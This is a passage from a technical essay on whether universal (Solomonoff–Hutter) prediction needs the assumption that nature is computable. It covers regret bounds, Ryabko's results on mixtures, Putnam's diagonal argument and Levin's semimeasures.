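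Under this prior, some methods do beat others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves this for supervised learning, though the advantage may be small. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for finding the highest value of an unknown function in few trials. Suppose the function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the search space is large enough, some points take many bits to describe, and a peak at such a point is less probable than a peak at the first point in the search space. Trying the easily described points first therefore helps, although again the advantage may be small.

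The reply works against the averaged theorems, and it can be made stronger. Treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to assuming that the data are tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin is a computable source, so it is already in Hutter's class, and the mixture's total excess loss on it is bounded by a constant. No method can predict the tosses better than chance, because past tosses carry no information about later ones.

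The reply doesn't answer Belot's theorem, which doesn't assume a distribution over sources that could be rejected as unrealistic. The reply also doesn't make the prior over programs neutral. Coin flips fed to a universal machine favor structured sequences only because a program turns them into data, and Howson and Sterkenburg want a justification for assuming that the data come from a program. The prior also depends on which universal machine we choose. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that we must make general assumptions about the world, and add that these generally perform well in practice. They therefore disagree with Howson more about how safe it is to assume computability, which is partly a question for physics, than about whether it is an assumption.

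### Two Church-Turing theses

Hutter's 2007 remark that an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis conflates the original thesis, which is about human calculation, with a thesis about nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Robin Gandy was perhaps the first to distinguish the original thesis explicitly, in 1980, from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. Much of the evidence for the original thesis is that Turing, Church, Post and Markov analyzed calculation in different ways and arrived at the same class of functions. The encyclopedia warns against extending this evidence to machines, because all four were analyzing methods that a human could follow.

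The Church-Turing thesis also doesn't establish that nature at large is computable. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that we should not use the thesis to restrict the laws of physics, because our confidence in it never rested on experiments with physical systems. Ord (2002), in *Hypercomputation*, agrees that we would learn little about the universe from knowing whether the thesis is true. An uncomputable physical system would therefore refute the physical thesis that nature is computable, but not the original thesis. Since the physical thesis is the premise in dispute, Hutter's remark gives it no independent support.

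The physical thesis has a narrow version, that no device we could build and use computes more than a Turing machine, and a bold version, that every physical process is computable. Hutter needs something close to the bold version, because data come from rivers and stock markets as well as from computers. But he needs only the probabilities to be computable, so quantum randomness is not a counterexample.

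The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses the example of a radioactive sample to show that the bold thesis is too strong. The sample's decays are recorded as a sequence, with a 1 for every second in which an atom decays and a 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random, the endless sequence is uncomputable with probability 1, because only countably many sequences are computable. In Hutter's setting, however, the source is the distribution rather than the sequence, and the distribution is computable if the half-life is. Neither the mixture nor someone who knows μ can foresee the digits.

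The constants in physical theories may be uncomputable, since most theories let quantities take any real value and almost all real numbers are uncomputable. If the half-life of an atom is one of these, then the true source is outside the class, even though physicists would call the theory of decay computable. Hutter's statement that all of today's theories are computable applies to their equations but not to the numbers that go into them. This has little effect on prediction, because a computable value close enough to the true half-life predicts almost as well. But taken literally, the assumption that the true source is computable is stronger than physics supports.

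### Proposals for uncomputable physics

Some physicists and philosophers have described systems that would go beyond a Turing machine in a more dramatic way. Each proposal depends on an idealization:

| Proposal | How it would exceed a Turing machine | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Certain Newtonian machines | Signals can cross any distance in as short a time as desired | Rigid rods of any length, messengers of any speed |
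| Accelerating Turing machine | Each step takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many steps fit into two units of time | Unlimited speed |
| Exact measurement | The digits of one physical quantity encode which programs halt | Unlimited precision |
| Malament-Hogarth spacetime | An observer learns in finite time the result of a computation that runs forever | A suitable spacetime, and a computer that never fails or runs out of memory |
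| Uncomputable quantum observables | A measurement reveals what no program can calculate | The ability to carry out any measurement that the mathematics allows |

The accelerating machine shows that such a device would need little else. To determine whether a program halts, it writes 0 on an answer square, simulates the program, and replaces the 0 with a 1 if the simulation halts. After two units of time, the square holds the correct answer, whether or not the program halts.

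*Practical intractability* (2012) argues that any attempt to state the aims of this research precisely runs into physical impossibilities under current theories. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) is more cautious. Its computable formulation of quantum theory limits the form that such computation could take but does not rule it out. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who described the quantum observables in the table, inferred from the Church-Turing thesis that nobody can measure them. Timpson rejects this inference for the reason given above.

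None of these proposals gives us reason to think that an actual data source is uncomputable. But their failure mainly supports the narrow thesis, because it shows only that we have no way to harness an uncomputable process. Such a process could still contribute to the data we observe. Geroch and Hartle (2018), in *Computability and Physical Theories*, note that we can apply the familiar theories of physics with an algorithm, but they find indications that no such algorithm may exist for one approach to quantum gravity. Ziegler (2008), in *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses*, recommends posing the question for one specific theory at a time, because "nature" in general is too vague. By that standard, Hutter's 2006 wording is the most defensible of his versions, because it referred to today's theories.

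In *Hutter's strong confidence in a computable universe*, a post on a mailing list for algorithmic information theory, the user fryolysis (2023) quoted Hutter's claim that assuming the world has some structure is about as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about it. The user doubted that a computable universe is such a weak assumption, and "some structure" is indeed much less specific than "computable". In a June 2025 reply, Gabriel Leuenberger proposed that computable probabilities at the most fundamental level of physics may be a strong assumption, while assuming them at some higher level may be weaker. The weaker assumption fits the way people use forecasts, since a meteorologist needs a good distribution for tomorrow's rain, and whether quantum gravity is computable makes no difference to the forecast.

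### Sources that contain the predictor

The assumption fails most clearly when the source reacts to forecasts, which requires no exotic physics. Prices move when traders act on a prediction, and a good poker player watches for signs of what the opponent expects.

In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid showed that Bayesian forecasters are certain, under their own priors, that they will be well calibrated in the long run. For example, they are certain that it will rain on about 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Dawid doubted that any prior could achieve this on every source, but did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled it out with a source that responds to the forecast. If the forecast probability of rain is x, the source makes it rain with probability x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − x otherwise.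 The resulting probability never equals the forecast. A forecast of 30 percent leads to an 80 percent chance of rain, and a forecast of 70 percent leads to a 30 percent chance.

A forecaster can still come close to the true probability with Oakes's source, since a forecast of 51 percent leads to a 49 percent chance of rain. Belot's 9/10 rule prevents this. When the rule is applied to the mixture ξ over all computable distributions, the source always gives probability 9/10 to the symbol that is less likely under ξ. With two symbols, each forecast then adds at least 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the sum of squared errors. If the source were computable, it would have a positive weight w in the mixture, and the central bound would keep the expected sum below ln(1/w) forever. For a source with a 100-bit program, this limit would be 69.3, and the sum would exceed it after 217 steps. Any other positive weight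 leads to the same contradiction, so the source is not computable.

A good reply to this is that the mixture ξ is uncomputable, so in a computable world nobody can run it and no source can react to it. But this defends the premise only for worlds that don't contain the predictor. Any predictor that someone runs is a program, and another program can run it and output the opposite of what it predicts, which is the idea behind Hilary Putnam's diagonal proof. The ideal mixture would learn to predict that second program, but the predictor in use would not. So when forecasts influence the data, there is always a possible source that a real forecaster cannot learn, even if all of physics is computable.

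Hutter has since worked on this problem as a co-author of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that belong to the universe they predict. Each agent forms beliefs about other agents, who are forming beliefs about it. Their predictions are guaranteed to converge only if each agent's class contains the true universe, including the agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this condition a "grain of truth", a term from game theory, and describes satisfying it as a central and non-trivial challenge. The class of computable universes does not meet the condition, because if two agents both predict with a mixture over that class, the agents themselves are an uncomputable process in the universe they share.

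Meulemans and colleagues therefore use a larger class. They start with all computable universes and let the programs consult a reflective oracle, a device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle returns the correct answer unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

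The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite "yes" would make it output 0 and a definite "no" would make it output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin, and the program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2. Random answers also prevent a contradiction when a source is designed to output whichever symbol its forecaster gives the lower probability, because once the forecast is exactly 1/2, neither symbol has a lower probability for the source to choose.

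With this oracle, a mixture over the class can belong to the class, and agents that use it can predict one another consistently. The class includes universes that contain other agents of the kind Hutter calls AIXI, which predict with a universal mixture and choose the actions with the highest expected reward. The class is therefore strictly larger than the one Hutter described in 2001 as large enough for all environments. It is still countable, because each member has a program, and it excludes any source that could detect a forecast of exactly 1/2 and contradict that one too.

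## What remains when the true source is outside the class

Schervish quipped that nature may not share the computability restrictions of statisticians. Those restrictions do apply to statisticians, because if we accept the original Church-Turing thesis, any forecasting method that a person could follow step by step can be written as a program. Sterkenburg therefore treats the class of computable distributions as a set of methods that someone might use to forecast, instead of a list of ways the world might be.

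Predictors and sources are the same kind of mathematical object, so the same mixture can be used with a different goal. It no longer has to identify the true source, but it should predict nearly as well as the best predictor in the mixture, whatever the data turn out to be. The aim is to keep most of what Hutter wanted while accepting Howson's point that no class contains everything that might be true.

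### A bound for every sequence

The regret of one predictor relative to another is the log loss it incurs beyond the other's on the same data. For the mixture ξ and any member νᵢ with weight wᵢ, we can bound the regret in four steps:

1. A predictor's total loss on x₁…xₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the whole string.
2. The regret of ξ relative to νᵢ is therefore ln( νᵢ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ).
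3. By dominance, ξ(x₁…xₙ) is at least wᵢ · νᵢ(x₁…xₙ).
4. The regret is therefore at most ln(1/wᵢ).

The argument is similar to the derivation of the central bound, but it doesn't involve μ or any averaging. The result holds for every string, including one that an adversary chose after studying the mixture. Averaging the result over the strings a source produces gives the companion bound, which still limited the three-coin mixture's loss on the 0.9 coin.

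Ryabko remarks that this simple trick may take some time to assimilate, because the constant depends only on the member's initial weight, not on the source or the posterior weights. At worst, all the other members assign the string zero probability, and the mixture's probability is wᵢ times νᵢ's.

Suppose a thousand tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. None of the three coins behaves like this. The fair coin does best, losing 693.1 nats, and the mixture loses 694.2. The mixture's regret relative to the three coins is therefore only ln 3, even though someone who noticed the alternation would lose almost nothing. The pool of all computable predictors contains a program that forecasts the alternation with certainty and loses nothing. If that program has weight w, the total loss of a mixture over the pool stays below ln(1/w), however long the alternation lasts.

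Regret also has the practical advantage that anyone can check it afterwards using only the forecasts and the outcomes. Calculating D_n, the expected excess loss relative to the source, requires the true probabilities, which nobody observes.

### Reichenbach's defence and expert advice

Sterkenburg compares this approach with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no argument can show that induction will succeed, since we can't rule out sequences on which it fails, but he argued that it will succeed if any method does. His method was the straight rule, which projects the frequency observed so far into the future. If the frequency of heads tends to a limit, the rule's estimates converge to that limit.

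Sterkenburg ultimately finds this version of the argument unconvincing. One weakness is that infinitely many other rules, including Laplace's, find the same limit, and however long we wait, some of them still disagree widely. Another is that the data may contain patterns beyond a frequency. On the alternating tosses, the straight rule eventually gives heads a probability of about 1/2 on every toss and so misses the alternation. The regret bound is better in both respects because it applies after any number of symbols and covers every method in the pool. The analogy is still incomplete, because the mixture over all computable predictors isn't itself computable and so isn't a method anyone could use.

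Computer scientists study a closely related problem called prediction with expert advice. Before each outcome, a forecaster hears from a number of experts. The forecaster assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise and tries to keep the total loss close to that of the best expert. A typical solution gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with the expert's accumulated loss. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, calls this clearly reminiscent of Bayesian updating. For log loss the two are the same, because the posterior weight of νᵢ is proportional to wᵢ · νᵢ(x₁…xₙ), which equals wᵢ · e^(−Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is the accumulated loss of νᵢ.

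A posterior weight can therefore be read as a measure of how well a hypothesis has predicted the data so far, instead of a degree of belief that it is the true source. On data from the 0.9 coin, nearly all the weight went to the 3/4 coin, which was not the source but had predicted the data best of the three coins in the class.

Hutter noted in 2003 that the error bounds for expert advice have the same structure as his own, although the algorithms and proofs are quite different. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has since based a defence of induction on results from this field. He calls it meta-induction because it applies induction to the past success of prediction methods.

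### Sources close to the class

Hutter keeps the idea of a true source, but several of his results cover sources outside the class. The simplest case is a weighted sum of members. Suppose someone picks either the 1/4 coin or the 3/4 coin at random and then tosses it forever. This source is not one of the three coins, because its tosses aren't independent, and early heads make later heads more likely. The three-coin mixture gives every string at least 2/3 of the probability that this source gives it, so the excess loss is at most ln(3/2), or about 0.41 nats. This is lower than the bound of 1.10 nats for a single coin.

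If the source is a sum of finitely many members ν with coefficients v_ν, dominance holds with a constant equal to the smallest ratio w_ν/v_ν, which is at least the smallest of the weights w_ν involved. Hutter extends this to infinite sums if every weight w_ν is at least some fixed fraction of its coefficient v_ν.

The coefficients don't have to be computable. If the person picks the 1/4 coin with probability Ω, the halting probability, and the 3/4 coin otherwise, then no program can compute the probability that the first toss is heads. The source is therefore outside the class of computable distributions, but a mixture over that class still learns to predict it, because once the person has picked a coin, every toss comes from that coin, and each coin's distribution is computable.

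Hutter's next case is a source μ that is not in the class but has a near neighbor there. If the total relative entropy of μ from some member μ̂ never exceeds a constant c, then

D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ̂) + c

The loss of the mixture relative to μ is the loss of μ̂ relative to μ plus the loss of the mixture relative to μ̂. The assumption limits the expected value of the first term to at most c, and the regret bound limits the second to at most ln(1/w_μ̂).

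For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads on toss t is 1/2 + 1/(4t) if the t-th binary digit of Ω is 1, and 1/2 − 1/(4t) if the digit is 0. This source is uncomputable, because computing its probabilities would give the digits of Ω. But its relative entropy from a fair coin is at most 1/(4t²) on toss t, and these terms add up to less than 0.42 nats. The loss bound for a mixture that contains the fair coin is therefore at most 0.42 nats higher than if the coin were exactly fair. Since D_n stays bounded, the forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, as they do when the source is in the class.

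The condition is strict because c has to bound the total divergence over the whole future. If a coin's bias differs from a member's by any fixed amount, the divergence between them grows with each toss and eventually exceeds any c. For the 0.9 coin, it grows by 0.072 nats per toss.

### A coin whose bias no program can compute

Hutter's third extension, from the 2007 paper, handles fixed differences too. It concerns the universal mixture ξ_U, Leonid Levin's version of Solomonoff's average. Besides the computable distributions, ξ_U includes lower semicomputable semimeasures, functions that resemble distributions except that the probabilities of a string's continuations may sum to less than that of the string itself. Write D_n(μ‖ξ) for the expected excess loss of ξ on the first n symbols from μ. Then for any computable mixture ξ and any source μ whatever,

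D_n(μ‖ξ_U) ≤ D_n(μ‖ξ) + K(ξ) ln 2

up to an additive constant. Hutter considers it safe to ignore uncomputable sources, but offers this result to anyone who is uneasy about a universal predictor that a simpler one might beat.

The proof treats the mixture ξ as a single member of the pool. A mixture is itself a distribution, so if a program can compute ξ, then ξ has a weight of about 2^(−K(ξ)) in ξ_U. Averaging the regret bound over data from μ then gives the inequality. The inequality is powerful because a computable mixture can average over sources that are mostly uncomputable. For example, almost all the coins in Laplace's family have uncomputable biases, but a short program can evaluate the formula for their average.

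The earlier bound of ln(n + 1) for Laplace's mixture is loose for a coin with an uncomputable bias close to 0.9. The bound came from replacing the chance of exactly k heads in n tosses by 1, but the number of heads varies, so that chance is much smaller. For a thousand tosses it is typically about 2.5 percent. The ratio of the coin's probability for the string to the mixture's is then about 25 instead of 1,001, and the expected excess loss is about 3.2 nats. As n grows, the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio grows like √n and the loss like (1/2) ln n. After a million tosses the loss is only about 6.7 nats.

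In Hutter's general version, the excess loss for a smooth family with d parameters grows like (d/2) ln n, because n observations determine each parameter to an accuracy of about 1/√n. Writing down a parameter that precisely takes about (1/2) log₂ n bits, and each bit adds ln 2 nats to the excess loss.

If a coin's bias is uncomputable, the universal mixture's total excess loss after n tosses is at most that of Laplace's rule, which grows like (1/2) ln n, plus a constant that doesn't depend on n. Its excess loss per toss therefore tends to zero. The same holds for a radioactive atom with an uncomputable half-life. If the coin's bias is computable, the universal mixture does better than Laplace's rule in the long run, because its total excess loss stays below a constant.

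Hutter adds that the universal mixture predicts a source well on average whenever some computable predictor does. In 1988 Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor whose average excess loss tends to zero on every stationary source, and Daniil Ryabko shows that a mixture over finite-memory sources with rational parameters does the same. A program can calculate that mixture if its weights are computable. The universal mixture's average excess loss therefore also tends to zero on every stationary source, even when the source's probabilities are not computable, so for stationary data Hutter does not need the premise that nature is computable.

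The guarantee is weaker than for sources in the class because it limits only the average loss, so occasional large errors can continue forever. It also does not cover sources whose statistics change in an uncomputable way, such as the one that always favors the symbol to which the mixture assigns lower probability.

### When the best predictor is also bad

Low regret is only as valuable as the rival's performance. Consider a string of a million bits that no program shorter than a million bits can print. Hutter quotes an inequality that limits how well any computable predictor P can do on such a string x:

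K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P)

up to a small correction. The term −log₂ P(x) is the predictor's loss in bits, which is also the length of the ideal code for x. A good predictor with a short program would therefore provide a short description of x, and x has none. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program must lose about 999,000 bits or more, while forecasting 1/2 at every step loses exactly 1,000,000. The mixture comes close to the best predictor in the pool, but this means doing hardly better than someone who ignores the data.

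Whether poor prediction of an incompressible string counts as failure depends on the source. If a fair coin produced the string, nobody could have predicted it. But if a deterministic source outputs the binary digits of Ω, whose initial segments are incompressible up to a constant, someone who knew the source would lose nothing, while every computable predictor loses about one bit per digit. The mixture's excess loss relative to this source grows without bound, even though its regret relative to any member of the pool stays bounded.

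Low regret also doesn't ensure that the forecasts converge on each sequence. Sterkenburg considers a natural hope, that whenever some member's forecasts converge to the correct symbols on a sequence, the mixture's do too, and reports that this is too much to ask. We can see why with two predictors, A and B, on the same sequence:

- On step t, A gives the correct symbol a probability of t/(t + 1). These probabilities tend to 1, and A's total loss after n steps is ln(n + 1).
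- B gives the correct symbol a probability of 1 on every step except steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where it gives it 1/2. B loses ln 2 on each of these steps, so its total loss after n steps is at most ln(n + 1).

B never has positive regret relative to A. But A's forecasts converge and B's don't, since B's keep returning to complete uncertainty. B's regret can still stay at or below zero because A's small errors also add up without limit. If A's total loss were finite, a predictor with bounded regret relative to A would also have finite total loss, so its forecasts would have to converge.

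The problem also affects universal mixtures. According to Sterkenburg, for any two of them there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge, even though each has bounded regret relative to the other. Such sequences have probability zero when the source belongs to the class, but without an assumption about the source, we have no grounds for dismissing them.

### Classes too large for positive weights

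Statisticians often work with uncountable classes, such as all stationary sources. Most members of such a class have zero weight, so the regret bound doesn't cover them. Ryabko has studied how much mixtures can still achieve.

If the source belongs to the class, the answer is favorable. Ryabko's 2009 theorem, that some countable mixture succeeds on a class if any predictor does, holds for completely arbitrary classes. For next-symbol forecasts, where success means that the average excess loss tends to zero, the proof builds the mixture from a successful predictor ρ:

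1. Fix a length n. For each member, collect the strings of length n to which it gives at least 1/n of the probability that ρ gives them. If that member is the source, the data fall in its collection with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n.
2. Choose the member whose collection has the highest probability under ρ. Then choose the member that adds the most probability to what the earlier choices already cover, and continue in this way. The k-th choice adds at most 1/k.
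3. Since ρ predicts every source in the class well, strings that are typical of a source can't have an exponentially small probability under ρ. A list of members that grows more slowly than exponentially with n therefore covers nearly all of them.
4. Give the k-th member on the list a weight proportional to 1/k². The cost of these weights, divided by n, tends to zero. Averaging the mixtures for all n, again with slowly decreasing weights, gives a single predictor.

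The choice of weights matters when the true source is outside the class. In Ryabko's example, member k of the class outputs k zeros and then ones forever, while the true source outputs only zeros. No member matches the source forever, but for any n, some member matches it on the first n symbols. With weights proportional to 1/k², the mixture loses about 11 bits on the first thousand zeros. With weights of 2^(−k), it loses 999 bits, almost one per symbol. If the source were in the class, its own weight would limit the total loss. Here the mixture has to rely on later and later members, so the weights must not shrink too fast.

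The 2009 theorem requires a predictor whose average excess loss vanishes on the whole class. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) removes that condition. It shows that for any class, some countable mixture of members guarantees the same average loss as the best possible predictor. One example is the class of all deterministic binary sequences in which a third of the symbols are ones. A coin that gives ones with probability 1/3 predicts each of them with a loss of about 0.918 bits per symbol, and no predictor can guarantee less. The coin is not in the class, but a countable mixture of the sequences does equally well in the long run. Ryabko's book adds a bound for finite times. For any class and any predictor, some mixture over the class loses at most about 8 log₂ n bits more than that predictor over the first n symbols, on every source in the class, or about 160 bits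 for a million symbols.

These theorems fail when the data can come from any source and the members of the class serve only as predictors to compare against. *Things Bayes can't do* proves this with a modified version of the same example. The class has one predictor for each sequence x in which a third of the symbols are ones. That predictor forecasts like the 1/3 coin as long as the data agree with x, and after the first disagreement it predicts the symbol 2 forever. If the data follow x, the predictor built on x loses 0.918 bits per symbol. A single predictor outside the class, essentially the 1/3 coin modified to limit its losses on runs of 2s, does equally well in the long run on all such sequences.

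No mixture over the class can match it. Such a sequence can begin in about 2^(0.918n) ways, and the prior has to divide its weight among them. On a typical sequence, the predictors that still agree with the data therefore hold a total weight of only about 2^(−0.918n). The mixture loses 0.918 bits per symbol because of this, on top of the 0.918 that each of these predictors loses. Its total loss is about 1.84 bits per symbol, compared with 1.58 for assigning equal probabilities to the three symbols. When the members are deterministic sequences, the same division of weight does no harm, because each member gives its own sequence a probability of 1 and the only loss comes from the weights.

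Ryabko argues that other general ways of combining predictors, not just Bayesian ones, would also fail on this class. But Ryabko also points out that such a class must be uncountable. Hutter's class is countable, so the regret bound still holds. The theorem shows that a mixture over an arbitrary set of models can't be relied on to do as well as the best of them when none of them is true.

For some classes, no predictor can match the best source in the class on all data. Ryabko (2010) proves in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* that the stationary sources are such a class. For every binary sequence, Ryabko constructs a stationary source that predicts it with a loss of about 0.58 bits per symbol. A predictor that matched the best stationary source would therefore need an average loss of at most about 0.58 bits on every binary sequence, but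 every predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on some binary sequence. If the comparison includes only sources with finite memory, such a predictor exists.

The same paper describes a compromise between knowing that the source is in the class and knowing nothing. We may doubt that the weather is a finite-memory process, for instance, but still expect some finite-memory model to predict it well. The three assumptions lead to different guarantees:

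| Assumption about the data | Goal | Does a mixture over the class achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source is in the class | The lowest average loss that any predictor can guarantee | Yes, for every class |
| Some member's average excess loss tends to zero | An average excess loss that also tends to zero | Yes, if any predictor can |
| None | An average loss no higher than the best member's in the long run | Yes for countable classes, not always for uncountable ones |

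Ryabko concludes that it is better to enlarge a class until it contains the source, even if some error then remains forever, than to rely on a class known to be wrong. This is close to Hutter's advice to choose a sufficiently large class. But Ryabko doesn't think the class has to consist of the computable distributions, and describes predicting all of them as the ultimate goal only for those who accept that all probabilities in the world are computable. Ryabko instead proposes modeling the parts of a process we understand and allowing any sequence for the rest. For example, a model of stock prices might specify what happens after a sharp drop and leave all other days unrestricted.

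## Whether the computable distributions can be listed

The mixture over all computable distributions exists because the class is countable, which means that some numbered list contains every member. To predict with the mixture, a program has to generate such a list, but any program that lists every member also lists functions outside the class.

We can't list the computable distributions by writing down all programs in order of length and crossing out those that don't compute a distribution. To stay on the list, a program must output a probability for every string, to any requested precision, and the probabilities of a string's continuations must always add up to that of the string. No finite number of checks can establish either condition. A cleverer method might avoid this problem, so ruling out every method requires a more general argument.

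### Why no program can print the list

The argument is easiest for functions that turn whole numbers into whole numbers. Such a function is total if it has a value for every input. Suppose a program could list all the total computable functions, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and nothing else. Define a new function by

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

If the list began with the constant 5, doubling and squaring, then g(1) would be 6, g(2) would be 5 and g(3) would be 10. A program can compute g(n) by running the listing program until the n-th function appears, applying that function to n and adding 1. So g is total and computable, and it must be on the list at some position k. Then g(k) equals both fₖ(k) and fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. Logicians call this diagonalization, because g changes the values on the diagonal of a table of all the functions.

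Adding 1 doesn't work for probabilities, but the mixture can take the place of g. Suppose a program could list all computable measures ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on:

1. Give νᵢ the weight 2^(−i). The measures after the n-th have a total weight of only 2^(−n), so a program can calculate the mixture to any precision from finitely many members. Twenty members are enough for an error below one millionth.
2. The mixture would therefore be a computable measure.
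3. By dominance, its total loss on any computable sequence would stay below a constant forever.

The third statement can't hold for a computable predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963.

### Putnam's theorem

Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define numerically how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam asked two things of any such definition. It should eventually recognize every computable pattern, as a good scientist might, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both requirements. Take any computable predictor of binary sequences and build a sequence as follows:

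1. Calculate the predictor's probability that the next symbol is 1, to within 0.01.
2. If the result is at least 0.5, make the next symbol 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Repeat with the longer string.

The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 0.51, so its log loss is at least 0.67 nats on every symbol. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can carry out the three steps. The small tolerance is necessary because no program can always determine whether a computable probability is above, below or equal to 1/2.

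For Laplace's rule, we can calculate the probabilities exactly and choose tails in a tie. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first toss is tails. The rule then gives heads a probability of 1/3, so the second toss is heads, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The tosses therefore keep alternating between tails and heads, which is a very simple pattern. We could add this pattern to the class and predict with the new mixture, but that mixture would also be computable and would fail on some other sequence.

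On the sequence that defeats the mixture, its loss would grow without limit, which contradicts the constant bound on that loss. So no program lists exactly the computable measures. Other weights can't make the mixture over these measures computable either, since with any positive weights it would learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff had already noted in 1964 that this mixture is not computable.

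One of Putnam's examples was a law under which exactly the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider that law, and he wanted to consider only finite-memory laws. This position is consistent, and classes of such laws have computable mixtures, but adopting it means giving up the claim to cover every computable source.

Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem by working with whatever hypotheses people propose. They adopt the first proposal that fits the data so far, and replace it when it fails. This method will find any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, builds on earlier criticism by Kevin Kelly and colleagues to argue that comparing this method with Bayesian prediction is unfair. No program can produce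 a stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis, and a Bayesian who is given the class of hypotheses from outside can do just as well. Putnam's theorem therefore limits all computable methods of prediction, and gives no reason to prefer a non-Bayesian one.

### Levin's larger class

Around 1970, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin avoided the listing problem by enlarging the class until a program could list it. The same step works for functions. Programs are finite texts, so we can list them all if we include those that never produce an output for some inputs. The function g then causes no contradiction, because if g is the k-th program on the list, it has no value at k.

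For probabilities, Levin used monotone Turing machines. Such a machine reads a stream of bits and writes a stream of symbols, and it can never erase what it has written. If the input bits are fair coin flips, the output is random, and the machine defines a probability that the output starts with any given string. The construction of the universal mixture then goes as follows:

1. Every computable measure comes from some monotone machine. To imitate a coin that lands heads three times in four, for example, a machine can read two flips at a time and write heads unless both are tails.
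2. Some machines stop writing. Suppose a machine copies its input, but stops forever if the first bit is 1. The output then starts with 1 with probability 1/2, but it starts with 10 or 11 with probability 0. The missing half makes this function a semimeasure instead of a measure.
3. A program can approximate any machine's output probabilities from below by the same method as Ω, except that it counts inputs that produce the string instead of programs that stop. The machines therefore define lower semicomputable semimeasures, and Levin showed that they define all of them.
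4. A program can list all monotone machines by listing their tables of rules. It doesn't have to check which of them stop writing.
5. Give each machine on the list a positive computable weight and add up the results. Lower bounds for the individual machines add up to a lower bound for the whole, so the mixture is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

The last step produces the universal mixture ξ_U, which belongs to the class it averages over and dominates every member. Putnam's construction doesn't refute ξ_U, because the construction has to calculate each forecast to within 0.01, and no program can do that for ξ_U.

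Levin's extension makes two changes at once. It accepts functions that we can only approximate from below, and it accepts missing probability. In 2005 Hutter examined whether one change would be enough, as part of a comparison of classes. The comparison asks whether a class has a universal element, a member that dominates all the others:

| Class | Does it have a universal element? |
|---|---|
| Computable measures | No |
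| Computable semimeasures | No |
| Lower semicomputable measures | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes |
| Limit-computable measures | No |
| Limit-computable semimeasures | No |

Allowing missing probability doesn't help by itself, since Putnam's construction also defeats a computable semimeasure (second row). The third row has the same members as the first because every lower semicomputable measure is computable. A measure has no missing probability, so the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, and lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on that one. For example, when the lower bounds for the four two-bit strings add up to 0.99, each bound is within 0.01 of the true probability.

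Levin's class is larger than the class of computable measures, but the distributions it adds are not measures, because each has some probability missing. If the data never stop, the true source is a measure, so it belongs to Levin's class only if it is computable. The larger class therefore makes the mixture easier to approximate but doesn't weaken Hutter's assumption about the source.

The last two rows of the table show that going further doesn't help. The proof adds a halting oracle to Putnam's construction, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. The construction can then calculate any limit-computable forecast to within 0.01 and contradict it, producing a sequence that is itself limit-computable. Some larger classes, including one that Jürgen Schmidhuber discovered, do have universal elements, but Hutter also shows that there is no largest class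 that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate.

### What happens to the missing probability

Suppose the universal mixture gives a probability of 0.5 to the next symbol being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1. We have to decide what to do with the remaining 0.2.

One option is to rescale the two numbers to 0.625 and 0.375. Rescaling at every step, as Solomonoff proposed, turns ξ_U into a true measure that still dominates every member of the class. But the rescaled version is only limit-computable. If it were lower semicomputable, it would also be computable, which Putnam's theorem rules out.

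The missing 0.2 can also be read as the probability that no further symbol will come. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter used this reading in 2016 for agents that act in an environment, where the end of the sequence amounts to the agent's death. More recently, Cole Wyeth and Hutter argued that treating the missing probability as ignorance is just as natural. In the example, the probability of a 1 would then lie between 0.3 and 0.5. The two readings can lead to different decisions, because the first requires the agent to know how bad death is and the second requires a rule for acting on a range of probabilities.

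Sterkenburg objects to the first reading because prediction of binary sequences was supposed to cover everything. If the world might end, we can encode that possibility in the symbols. In Sterkenburg's view, semimeasures are mainly a formal device for getting a class with a universal element. The convergence theorem gives this view some support, because it implies that the missing part shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the source is a computable measure.

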